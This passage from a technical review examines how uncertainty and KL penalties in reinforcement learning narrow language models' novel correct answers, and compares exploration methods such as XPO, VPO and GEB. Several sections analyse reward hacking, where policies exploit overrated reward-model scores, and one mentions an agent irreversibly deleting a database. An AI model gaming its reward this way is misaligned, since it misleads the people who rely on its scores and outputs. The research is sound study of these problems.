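so the common answer's lead grows. The measured α overstates this effect if put straight into the formula, because it applies to the average per token and the formula uses the whole answer. For two answers of L tokens, the exponent is 1 + α/(βL). With α = 0.57 and 200 tokens, a lead of 100 to 1 becomes about 114 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 370 to 1 at β = 0.01. The bias is therefore mild under a moderate KL penalty and serious under a weak one.

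More comparisons from the same raters would shrink the uncertainty penalty but not this bias. To detect the bias, a developer can compare the scores of verified answers at λ = 0, pairing each familiar answer with a rare one. If the familiar answers still score higher, at least part of the problem is in the scores, not the penalty.

Language models acting as judges can have the same preference. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested eight models and found that they gave higher ratings than people did to text that was easy to predict, whether or not the models had written it. The study looked only at finished models, so it couldn't show where the preference came from.

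In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training. Each checkpoint wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. The models' own stories became more predictable over training. When measured with a base model from the other family, OLMo-2's stories became 7 to 9 percent less surprising per token, and Zephyr's 24 to 25 percent. Nearly all of that change came at fine-tuning.

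When the models were asked which of two stories was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the data can't rule out growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most, or 2.7 on an average pair. OLMo-2's base model already favored the more predictable story by about 2.6 points, so a judge's preference for predictable text may come mostly from pretraining. These were small models judging fiction, and none was a reward model trained on comparisons. The two stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so they differed in more than predictability.

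The study also found a problem with using a judge to measure blandness. When asked which story was more creative, every trained judge failed to prefer a story to the same words in random order, a basic test that both base models passed. One judge chose the scrambled version 87 percent of the time. All the trained judges passed when asked which story was better.

Even base models write more predictably than professionals. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) had 28 models continue published short stories one sentence at a time. Each model then scored how surprising its own sentence and the original sentence were. The original sentences were typically two to four times as surprising. Some of this gap arises because a model tends to assign high probability to its own samples. Sui therefore relied mainly on a measure that corrects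 for how likely a sentence is without its context, and the gap remained.

The gap was wider for models with instruction tuning or reasoning training, so post-training probably adds to it. But the study compares writers with models and never varies an evaluator or a penalty, so it can't show which part of post-training is responsible. Stories also have no correct answer, so the gap isn't evidence about novel correct answers.

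### Concentration without evaluator error

Variety can disappear even when a program checks every answer perfectly. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu study a policy that chooses among a few possible answers and climbs steadily toward higher expected reward. They prove that the probabilities of any two answers, i and j, change according to

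d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

where an answer's advantage, a, is its reward minus the policy's current average. If both answers are correct, their advantages are equal, but the common one has a larger p and so pulls further ahead. Training reinforces what the policy already does often.

Suppose a familiar correct answer has a probability of 20 percent, a novel correct one has 0.2 percent, and a single wrong answer has the rest. Solving the equation for this case shows that the novel answer's probability rises to about 0.25 percent when the policy is right half the time, then falls to about 0.05 percent by the time the policy is right 99 percent of the time. The familiar answer starts out 100 times as likely as the novel one and ends up roughly 2,000 times as likely, with no evaluator error and no penalty of any kind.

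The three researchers call collapse inevitable, which is a little strong when answers are equally good. As wrong answers disappear, the advantages of the correct ones approach zero, so the leading answer pulls ahead ever more slowly. Their model also treats answers as separate options, whereas training a real language model on one answer changes the probability of others. But in their experiment on a small grid with four equally good goals, ordinary training put most of the probability on one goal. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the batch recovered all four.

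*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, October 2026) measured this kind of collapse in language models. The researchers built ModeBench, a set of problems with many correct solutions, such as coloring a graph or planning a meal within limits. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem, and diversity among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterward.

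Because the reward came from an exact checker, an uncertainty penalty can't have caused this fall. To see whether the training process had caused it, d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training on all of them equally. On a smaller model, this raised the effective number of solutions to 1.9 times that of ordinary training and increased the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 90 percent. The reward stayed the same, so forgetting rare successes seems to account for much of the fall.

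They also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty preserved more diversity but solved fewer problems. On average the stored examples gave a better trade-off, though the KL penalty did better on the two kinds of problem where the starting model already gave varied answers. As the formula for the best policy implies, a KL penalty can hold back a rare answer, but it is unlikely to explain why a policy has become much narrower than its reference model.

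A loss of variety can also spread to problems where it lowers accuracy. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers that models gave during reinforcement learning. The model in training tried fewer different answers than the base model on questions that neither had yet solved. Learning to repeat itself on solved questions seems to have made it try fewer different answers on unsolved ones.

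Averaging over people who disagree could also make a model bland. Suppose three equal-sized groups of users each love a different answer, giving it 1 and the other two 0, and all three groups give a bland fourth answer 0.4. The bland answer has the highest average, 0.4 against 0.33, so ordinary training favors it even without an uncertainty penalty (λ = 0). *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a set of answers by the best one for each possible reward function. With two answers per set, a policy that picks evenly among the three loved answers averages 0.56, while one that always gives the bland answer still gets 0.4. Reward uncertainty can therefore lead to more variety or less, depending on how the training objective uses it.

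### What the usual measures miss

Researchers often track entropy, −Σ π(y) · log π(y) over all answers y, which counts wrong answers as variety. Suppose a model gives each of two correct solutions 5 percent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 90 wrong answers. If training makes it give only the two correct solutions, each half the time, its entropy falls from 4.4 to 0.7, although both solutions are ten times as common.

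A model's score for varied wording can rise even as its outputs become more similar in meaning. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, the Think models' score for varied wording on a story-writing task rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Surprise per token can also mislead, because it overrates short stories when they are scored without the writing prompt. Nik Khah and Bahreini first scored stories this way, which made the opening tokens look very surprising. A one-word story, "Silence", looked highly original because it was short. They corrected this by including the prompt and counting only the story's own tokens.

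Counting correct answers in a fixed number of attempts avoids those problems but mixes variety with accuracy. d'Aliberti and colleagues show that both pass@k and the number of distinct correct solutions rise when a model is right more often. They propose measuring the chance that two correct answers use different solutions, which is

1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. The invented figures below describe a problem with four correct solutions. Before training, the model is right 10 percent of the time and uses all four equally. Afterward it is right 90 percent of the time, but 97 percent of its correct answers use the same solution.

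| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within 8 attempts (pass@8) | 57% | 100% |
| Distinct correct solutions in 8 attempts | 0.73 | 1.21 |
| Chance that two correct answers differ | 75% | 6% |
| Share of all output using the other three solutions | 7.5% | 2.7% |

The first two measures improve while the other three solutions become much rarer. The gap between accuracy and variety can be large in practice. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, was correct in all 1,024 attempts at 128 graph-coloring problems, but 95 percent of pairs of its answers to the same problem gave the same coloring. This test used a finished commercial model, so it can't show which part of training made the answers so alike.

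The chance that two correct answers differ doesn't measure novelty either. If the familiar answer rises from 20 to 99 percent of all answers and the novel one from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, the novel answer becomes twice as common, but the chance that two correct answers differ falls from 2.0 to 0.8 percent.

A developer can most closely measure M, the share of output that is both novel and correct, by drawing a large sample of answers from the reference model and grouping them by solution. The developer then counts the policy's verified correct answers whose solutions do not appear in that sample. Executable checks like those in ModeBench can group answers reliably. For proofs and other free-form answers, whoever groups the solutions by main idea should ideally not know which policy wrote them.

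As in the dispute over base models, whether a solution counts as new depends on how many samples are drawn from the reference model. If a solution is missing from n independent samples, the 95 percent upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, or 0.3 percent for 1,000 samples. A second set of samples from the reference model shows how many correct answers would look new by chance alone. Every policy should be compared with the same set of reference samples, because a smaller set would make more answers look new.

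The way a developer asks for answers also affects the count. After DPO, the Tulu model's diversity score was 10.8 percent when Zhang and colleagues asked for one poem at a time, and about 30 percent when they asked for five poems with a probability for each. The model could still produce much of the variety that it seldom showed when asked for a single poem. Asking more often may not reveal such variety. After 512 attempts per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol had found less than 2 percent of the possible solutions to ModeBench's Python problems.

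### A trial that isolates the penalty

No published study appears to vary only the uncertainty penalty and count novel correct answers. Yu and colleagues come closest with their re-ranking test, but they measured accuracy. Coste and colleagues measured the gold score and the ensemble's disagreement.

The missing experiment would train four versions of a model, one for each combination of the two penalties being on or off. Everything else has to stay the same, including the starting model, prompts, reward models, samples per prompt, learning rate and number of steps. If the uncertainty penalty uses an ensemble, the versions without that penalty should still train on the ensemble's mean score, because averaging alone can change the result. The reward model supplies the training reward, and a program checks answers only for the final measurement.

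The main outcome is the share of held-out prompts on which a single sampled answer is correct and uses a solution absent from the reference sample. To compare two versions with shares p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts each needs is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two shares. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Detecting a fall from 4 to 2 percent takes about 1,140 prompts per version, and a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent takes about 4,700. Several answers per prompt would reduce these numbers, though not in proportion. With eight answers and a correlation of 0.3 between them, 1,140 prompts would become about 440.

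These numbers cover only the uncertainty from sampling prompts and answers. Two runs with identical settings can also differ by chance, and adding prompts would not fix that, so each version needs several runs with different random seeds. With five runs each, a two-point fall would be hard to detect if the share's standard deviation between identical runs were more than about one percentage point.

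The trial needs all four versions because the two penalties can do more harm together than apart. The following shares of novel correct answers are invented.

| | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty penalty | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Uncertainty penalty | 3.6% | 1.0% |

The uncertainty penalty causes a two-point loss when the model is also trained with a KL penalty, but only a 0.4-point loss without one. A developer who always trained with a KL penalty would blame the uncertainty penalty for the two-point loss, though removing either penalty would recover most of the lost answers. Confirming that the penalties interact takes about twice as many prompts per version as detecting a difference of the same size between two versions.

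If the version with neither penalty exploits the reward model badly, it may produce few correct answers of any kind, and adding the uncertainty penalty could then increase the number of novel ones. The developer should therefore report total accuracy and the reward model's score alongside the main outcome.

A penalty can also lower the number of novel correct answers by slowing training. Comparing the versions at several checkpoints, including ones with equal KL divergence from the reference model, helps reveal this. A fifth version could test the mechanism more directly by shuffling the uncertainty values among the answers to each prompt before subtracting them. The penalties would then have the same sizes but no connection to which answers the evaluator was unsure about. If novel correct answers fell just as much with the shuffled penalty, the likely cause would be a noisier reward, and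 a better uncertainty signal alone might not restore them.

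## Deciding when to explore and when to hold back

If training keeps a policy away from answers the evaluator is uncertain about, nobody judges those answers and the evaluator stays uncertain. Exploration can reduce that uncertainty by producing some of those answers and having them judged. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely an uncertain answer is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone finds out if the answer was right.

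Suppose an uncertain answer is right with probability 0.3. It is worth 1 if it is right and costs c if it is wrong. A familiar answer, such as a partial solution, is sure to be worth 0.2. Trying the uncertain answer once pays if

0.3 − 0.7c > 0.2

so c must be below about 0.14. For a general probability p, the limit is (p − 0.2)/(1 − p). It is 0.6 when p is 0.5 and 7 when p is 0.9. When p is 0.2 or less, a single try never pays, even if mistakes are free.

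Feedback raises the limit on c if a reliable check follows the first try and n more problems of the same kind come up later. The policy can then use the new answer if it was right and the familiar one if it wasn't. Each later problem is worth 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.44 on average, instead of 0.2. The limit becomes (0.1 + 0.24n)/0.7, which is 0.49 for one later problem and 3.6 for ten.

An uncertainty penalty is a rough way to penalize mistakes. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the reward has mean p, the probability of being right, and variance p(1 − p). Subtracting λ times the variance is the same, on average, as subtracting λp for a wrong answer. In the example, a penalty of 0.14 for a wrong answer corresponds to λ ≈ 0.48. The same λ would subtract only 0.014 for a wrong answer that had a 3 percent chance of being right, though the harm might be just as great.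 A developer who knows roughly how much harm a mistake does, c, and has a calibrated estimate of p can subtract (1 − p)c directly.

### Seeking out uncertain answers

Recognizing a correct proof is often easier than writing one. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that a model could therefore go beyond its training data by proposing new answers and having them judged. Ordinary online training does this only passively. The current policy writes answers, a judge compares them, and the policy trains on the growing set of comparisons.

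Xie and colleagues proved that passive sampling can fail for a very long time. In their example, a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference model almost never gives the better one. Online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the best achievable KL-penalized reward for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. A KL penalty this weak would let the policy switch to the better answer, but the policy never samples that answer during those rounds, so training gets no evidence that it is better.

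Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO objective. In each round, the current policy gives one answer, the reference model gives another, and a judge compares them. Training then minimizes

α · Σ log π(reference model's answers) + DPO loss

The added term, with strength α, lowers the probability of the reference model's answers, which leaves more for others. The DPO loss resists this for answers that did well in comparisons. To see why the term amounts to optimism, take the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and rearrange it:

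β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − V

Here V is the highest KL-penalized reward available on the prompt. If the comparisons have established the rewards of the reference model's answers, a lower log π for those answers implies a higher V. The policy therefore behaves as if better answers exist. If they do, the policy gets more reward. Otherwise, the new comparisons show that they don't, and V falls.

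With T comparisons, the best policy found falls short of the optimum by an amount that shrinks as √(C/T), ignoring constants and logarithms. C measures how well the best possible set of data could cover the answers of all the policies considered. In the two-answer example, C is at most 2, however badly the reference model covers the better answer. But the proof assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward and that the optimizer finds the minimum, which the added term makes harder.

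Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, with a learned preference model as the judge. The final model scored 29.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 percent on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 percent for the same training without the added term. On GSM8K, it scored 76.0 percent, compared with 72.9 percent. They warn that a different random seed can change chat win rates by 3 or 4 points, so chance could explain the chat gains. They did not count novel correct answers.

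### One sign for optimism or pessimism

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derived a method, VPO, that switches between exploring and holding back when a single sign changes. It fits a reward model r by minimizing

(error in predicting the comparisons) − s · α · J*(r)

where J*(r) is the highest KL-penalized reward that any policy could earn if r were true. With s = +1, the fit favors reward models under which a very good answer exists, which suits online training. With s = −1, it favors reward models under which even the best policy earns little, which suits a fixed dataset. Neither version needs an explicit estimate of uncertainty. The second term has most influence where the comparisons say little about the rewards.

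Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the fit could raise J* by adding a constant to every score, without changing the policy. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring scores to average zero over a fixed distribution of "calibration" answers. The objective then becomes the DPO loss plus s · αβ times the average log-probability of those answers. Optimism pushes the policy to make the calibration answers less likely, and pessimism pushes it to make them more likely.

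If the calibration answers come from the reference model, the pessimistic version favors familiar answers. In the offline guarantee, however, the weight α on this bias is the square root of the number of comparisons, while the DPO loss sums over all of them, so the bias weakens relative to the data as comparisons accumulate. Winning many comparisons can outweigh the bias against a novel correct answer, but an answer that nobody has compared has no data to offset it.

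Both guarantees assume that the reward is a linear function of known features. Offline, the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons if they cover the best policy's answers. Online, the average shortfall per round shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, but the bound contains the factor exp(2B + B/β), where B limits the size of the reward model's weights. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 160,000, so the bound is of little use for runs of realistic length.

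The pessimistic version of VPO resisted overtraining on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy held steady after 1,000 training steps, while DPO's fell sharply. But the model could only choose from fixed options, so this test can't show whether pessimism costs it novel answers. Cen and colleagues tested the optimistic version on a 7-billion-parameter chat model and compared its AlpacaEval 2 win rates with published results for DPO.

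| Round | DPO | Optimistic VPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The optimistic version led after one round, but its lead had disappeared by the third. On a summarization task, however, it beat online DPO in direct comparisons, and the stronger of two exploration settings did better. Its win rate also fluctuated more during training, which Cen and colleagues attribute to the more varied data it collects.

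### Bonuses that favor familiar answers

An exploration bonus can fail to encourage exploration. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) require an optimistic bonus to raise an answer's probability more strongly the less often earlier policies gave that answer. In practice, the reference model stands in for those earlier policies. Li, Oh and Li then examined a bonus equal to J*(r), without the zero-average requirement.

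They proved that this bonus leaves the resulting policies unchanged under the usual KL penalty. Under several other measures of divergence, it pushes the policy toward the reference model. J* already includes the penalty for diverging from the reference model, so the easiest way to raise it is to raise the rewards of answers that the reference model often gives. Their experimental results were consistent with this. A Mistral model trained with the usual KL penalty had a 78.4 percent win rate against the starting model, with or without the bonus. With the KL divergence reversed, the bonus lowered the win rate from 51.1 to 47.5 percent.

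This result counts mostly against the theory behind the bonuses in XPO and VPO. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the practical versions of both methods depart from the failed formulation and fit within their own framework.

Li and colleagues' fix, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), changes the reward inside the bonus to cancel the pull toward the reference model. In its simplest form under the usual KL penalty, GEB rewards the policy for giving less probability to answers sampled from the reference model. In practice, they apply it only to answers that lost their comparisons, so that it doesn't make preferred answers less likely. Some of the benefit may therefore come from further lowering the probability of losing answers rather than from exploration.

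On general chat prompts, three versions of GEB raised the Mistral model's win rate from 78.4 percent to between 79.7 and 81.0 percent. The trained policies gave more answers that were rare under the reference model, but their wording was hardly more varied. The share of distinct four-word sequences in the sampled text went from 0.842 to between 0.842 and 0.845.

A test on harder problems comes closer to measuring novel correct answers. Li and colleagues started with about 17,000 math problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B, the reference model, solved within two attempts. They trained on the remaining 12,000, using a program to check the answers. The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

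| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% |
| GEB, lowest of three versions | 92.8% | 64.6% | 28.2% |
| GEB, highest of three versions | 93.0% | 65.8% | 29.5% |

This is the best evidence here that a bonus helps when correct answers are uncommon, though it is less clear how uncommon they were. A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time fails twice in a row 81 percent of the time, so many of the 12,000 problems probably had correct answers that were only moderately rare. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain there amounts to about two more solved. The program also supplied reliable labels, and a learned reward model would not have.

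### What rare answers cost to find

Even with accurate feedback, a very rare answer can take an enormous number of samples to find. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) proved that an exploring method can need little feedback even when the reference model has poor coverage. But in the worst case its computation is still large, because the number of samples it draws must grow with the coverage coefficient, up to a limit exponential in 1/β. This lower bound remains when feedback is accurate, whereas the one for selecting from a fixed set of samples comes from missing information.

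In the proof, there is one hidden high-reward answer that the reference model rarely gives. A method can try settings of the policy until one favors that answer, but the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Or it can sample from the reference model until the answer turns up, which takes about 10,000 samples if the model gives it once in 10,000 tries.

A weaker KL penalty lets the policy pursue rarer answers, so it also increases the potential downside. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy's coverage coefficient can't exceed exp(1/β), which also limits rejection sampling. Halving the penalty weight β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises this limit from about 22,000 to 485 million.

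Foster and colleagues designed a method, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It first explores and then holds back:

1. Draw many pairs of answers from the reference model. Ask for rewards only when the difference between the two answers' features is one that earlier feedback covers poorly.
2. Fit a reward model to the feedback.
3. Sample from the reference model again and favor answers with high estimated rewards, but ignore any reward difference that the feedback from step 1 covers poorly.
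4. Have the chosen answers judged, then refit and repeat.

The coverage measure has the same form as the uncertainty of a Bayesian last layer. The number of judgments in step 1 depends on the number of features and the required precision, so the feedback needed stays bounded even as more pairs are drawn to find rarer answers. The computational burden continues after training, because each answer from the finished policy may take a number of samples on the order of the coverage coefficient.

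Foster and colleagues also proved that methods which explore only by changing the training objective, as XPO does, can't in general get the same guarantee with a practical amount of computation. All these results assume that the policy is a reweighting of the reference model by a linear function of features. Training a whole network could do better if it learns features that make rare answers easier to find, or worse if it fails to learn useful features.

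### Stronger judges and several answers

A developer can have a stronger model judge uncertain answers instead of penalizing or rewarding their uncertainty. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system that sends a comparison to a more capable and more expensive language model when the reward model's uncertainty is high, and otherwise uses the reward model's result. For the same number of calls to the stronger model, this produced more accurate comparisons than sending them at random.

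Suppose the reward model is unsure about 20 percent of comparisons and gets 60 percent of those right, along with 90 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 84 percent. If the stronger judge gets 80 percent of the unsure cases right, sending it all of them raises accuracy to 88 percent. Sending it a random fifth of all comparisons would raise accuracy only to about 85 percent, if it did no better than the reward model on the easy ones. (These figures are invented.)

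Sending uncertain cases to a judge instead of penalizing them gives a novel correct answer a chance to earn a high score. But this misses novel answers that the reward model confidently underrates, so the developer should also send the judge a random sample of confident cases. The judge may also score predictable text higher, as the language models in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* did.

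Another option is to give several different answers. GX-Chen and colleagues developed this idea in their June 2026 work on reward uncertainty, in which training scores a set of n answers by the best one under each possible reward function. They derived how the best policy divides its probability among answers when each reward function accepts a different one. If two reward functions have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a policy trained on sets of two gives their respective answers 70 and 30 percent of the time. With sets of eight, the split is nearly even, at 53 and 47 percent.

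This helps only if someone can choose among the answers. Always giving the likelier answer is right 70 percent of the time, no matter how many times the user asks. A single answer from the 70–30 policy is right 58 percent of the time, but at least one of two answers is right 79 percent of the time. A developer whose users see one unchecked answer would lose 12 percentage points of accuracy by training this way.

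GX-Chen and colleagues also compared their method with two pessimistic rules for ensembles, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on math problems with eight judges, of which six, three or one had the right answer. Their method was more robust to the wrong judges than either pessimistic rule or ordinary training. Models trained with it also solved more AIME 2025 problems when allowed several attempts. The method relies on the judges making different mistakes, because if they all made the same one, their agreement would look like certainty.

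### The case for holding back

Good answers may lie where the evaluator is uncertain, but reward hacking is also easier there. An exploration bonus steers the policy toward answers the evaluator is uncertain about, and if the same evaluator then scores them, its errors enter the training data. As with best-of-N, trying more answers makes it more likely that one is badly overrated, and training then makes that answer more common. The guarantees for XPO and VPO don't cover this case because they assume that the feedback reflects the true reward.

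Feedback can also be slow or expensive. Foster and colleagues note that human labels cost money and that running code or checking a formal proof can take a lot of computation. Exploration produces many answers that turn out to be useless, so the time, money and computation it takes depend on how many answers need judging.

Some mistakes leave no chance to learn. A wrong proof on a scratch pad does no damage, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a database can't improve its estimate and try again. The usual argument for optimism applies only when the learner can survive its errors and correct them.

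Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study dangers that designers can't list in advance. Their idealized agent keeps a set of world models that fit its experience and chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the worst of them. A single parameter controls how many models the set includes. Under certain assumptions about the agent's class of models, they proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause an unprecedented event, even if its designers never specified that event.

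Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so it can hand control to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. It does this less and less often over time, while its performance comes to at least match the mentor's. The agent can therefore learn new behavior from the mentor without the risk of trying it first.

One reply is that nobody can run this agent, because it needs a class of models rich enough to describe the real world and far more computation than any computer has. The agent's guarantee doesn't apply to a penalty on the variance of five reward models. All five may miss the same danger, in which case their scores will agree and the penalty will be small.

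Matching the mentor is also a modest goal for someone who wants solutions that no mentor knows. The theorem allows the agent to do better but doesn't guarantee it, and its safeguard against unprecedented events applies to good ones as well as bad. However, a new idea doesn't need to have new effects in the world. For example, a model can write an unfamiliar proof for a checker to read even if it can do nothing else. Developers can then restrict the model's actions and leave the content of its answers free, whereas an uncertainty penalty on answers restricts their content.

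### Does early caution cause later reward hacking?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that training a model more conservatively can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at KL strengths of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each version further against three small reward models and tracked its true accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of reward-hacking damage rose with KL strength, from 31 to 43 to 146. They explain that strong conservatism lowers the policy's entropy, which concentrates it on answers that the reward models score inaccurately.

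The evidence for this is very weak. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation across three values, but this could easily be due to chance, since three values in random order come out in increasing order one time in six. The entropies of the three DPO models were almost identical, at 0.81 to 0.82, so there was hardly any loss of entropy to explain the result. The theory is also inconsistent, because the main text states that entropy falls as the KL strength rises, but the derivation in the appendix shows that entropy rises.

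The damage measure has a more serious problem. It adds up only the positive stretches of a gap, the relative change in the reward models' score minus the relative change in true accuracy. Reward hacking should make this gap positive, but it was mostly negative, so true accuracy did better than the score. Sahoo and colleagues read the negative values backwards, as a sign that the reward models overestimated performance.

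In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as −3 million. The formula divides each value by its starting level plus a constant of about 10⁻⁷, so it would give −3 million if accuracy was zero in the first batch and later reached about 36 percent. In that case, almost any correct answer in a later batch would push the gap far below zero regardless of how much hacking took place, and the run's low damage score would not be evidence that hacking was low.

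The later training also used a KL penalty that grew with the original one, so the three runs differed in more than their offline stage. The idea could still be right. Nakamoto and colleagues found that conservative training caused harm in simulated robots, though through a different mechanism. A good test for language models would need many seeds, the same later-stage penalty in every run, and a gap measured in percentage points.

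### Training in a sandbox and answering users

In sandboxed training, the model's answers have no effect outside the training system, so a wrong answer wastes only the computation and the work of judging it. A developer can therefore let the model try answers that have a small chance of being right, as long as the evaluator can tell which ones are right.

If the evaluator passes a wrong answer, the harm comes later, when training has made that answer common and people use it. Let q be the chance that the evaluator passes a wrong answer, and suppose that it passes every right one. A right answer improves on the familiar one by 0.8. A wrong answer that passes loses the familiar answer's 0.2 and costs c each time someone relies on it. Exploration improves later answers on average if

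0.8p > (1 − p) · q · (c + 0.2)

The table gives the highest q for which this holds.

| Chance that a tried answer is right | Mistake costs 1 | Mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.08% |

Searching for rarer correct answers therefore requires a much more reliable evaluator, because many more wrong answers could pass. AI judges of proofs can be far too unreliable for this. If Llama 4 Maverick and the human graders in *QEDBENCH* marked the same proofs, their pass rates imply that the model passed at least 70 percent of the proofs that the humans failed. A developer with such a judge has good reason to keep penalizing uncertainty or to pay for better feedback before exploring.

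In deployment, a user may act on an answer before anyone finds out whether it is right. The rule for a single try then applies, and the uncertain answer's probability of being right must exceed (0.2 + c)/(1 + c), where c is the loss from a mistake. That threshold is 60 percent if the loss is 1 and 93 percent if it is 10. The 30 percent answer from the first example falls below both. It might be acceptable in a brainstorming tool, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of reading.

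Training and deployment can therefore call for different amounts of caution. A developer can let the model explore during training where a reliable check exists, and apply an uncertainty penalty only when selecting an answer for a user. The model then keeps its ability to write novel answers, and the developer can change the penalty without retraining. This requires sampling several answers per question. It also doesn't protect the training run, which still needs a KL penalty, an uncertainty penalty or fresh labels where only a learned reward model scores the answers.

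A little new evidence can also remove the need for caution, as in the bandit example, where 19 more trials changed the choice. When a deployed system is uncertain about a common kind of question, having people check some of its answers may help more than any adjustment to λ.

### When a proof checker decides

Formal mathematics comes closest to having an evaluator with no false passes. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, regardless of how familiar the argument looks. In the table's terms, q is practically zero, so even a tiny chance of being right can justify a try if it doesn't take too much computation. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean.

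On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean (Scott Aaronson, "The Mathocalypse", October 2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so an efficient way to do it would also solve a huge class of problems widely thought to have no efficient solution. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new.

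A reward model trained on earlier proofs might well have been uncertain about such a construction, and a penalty would then have lowered the proof's score. The checker could verify the proof regardless of that uncertainty. But the case doesn't show what penalties the model was trained with, so it can't show whether an uncertainty penalty would have prevented the discovery. If training had made new constructions too unlikely, the model might never have written this proof for the checker to accept.
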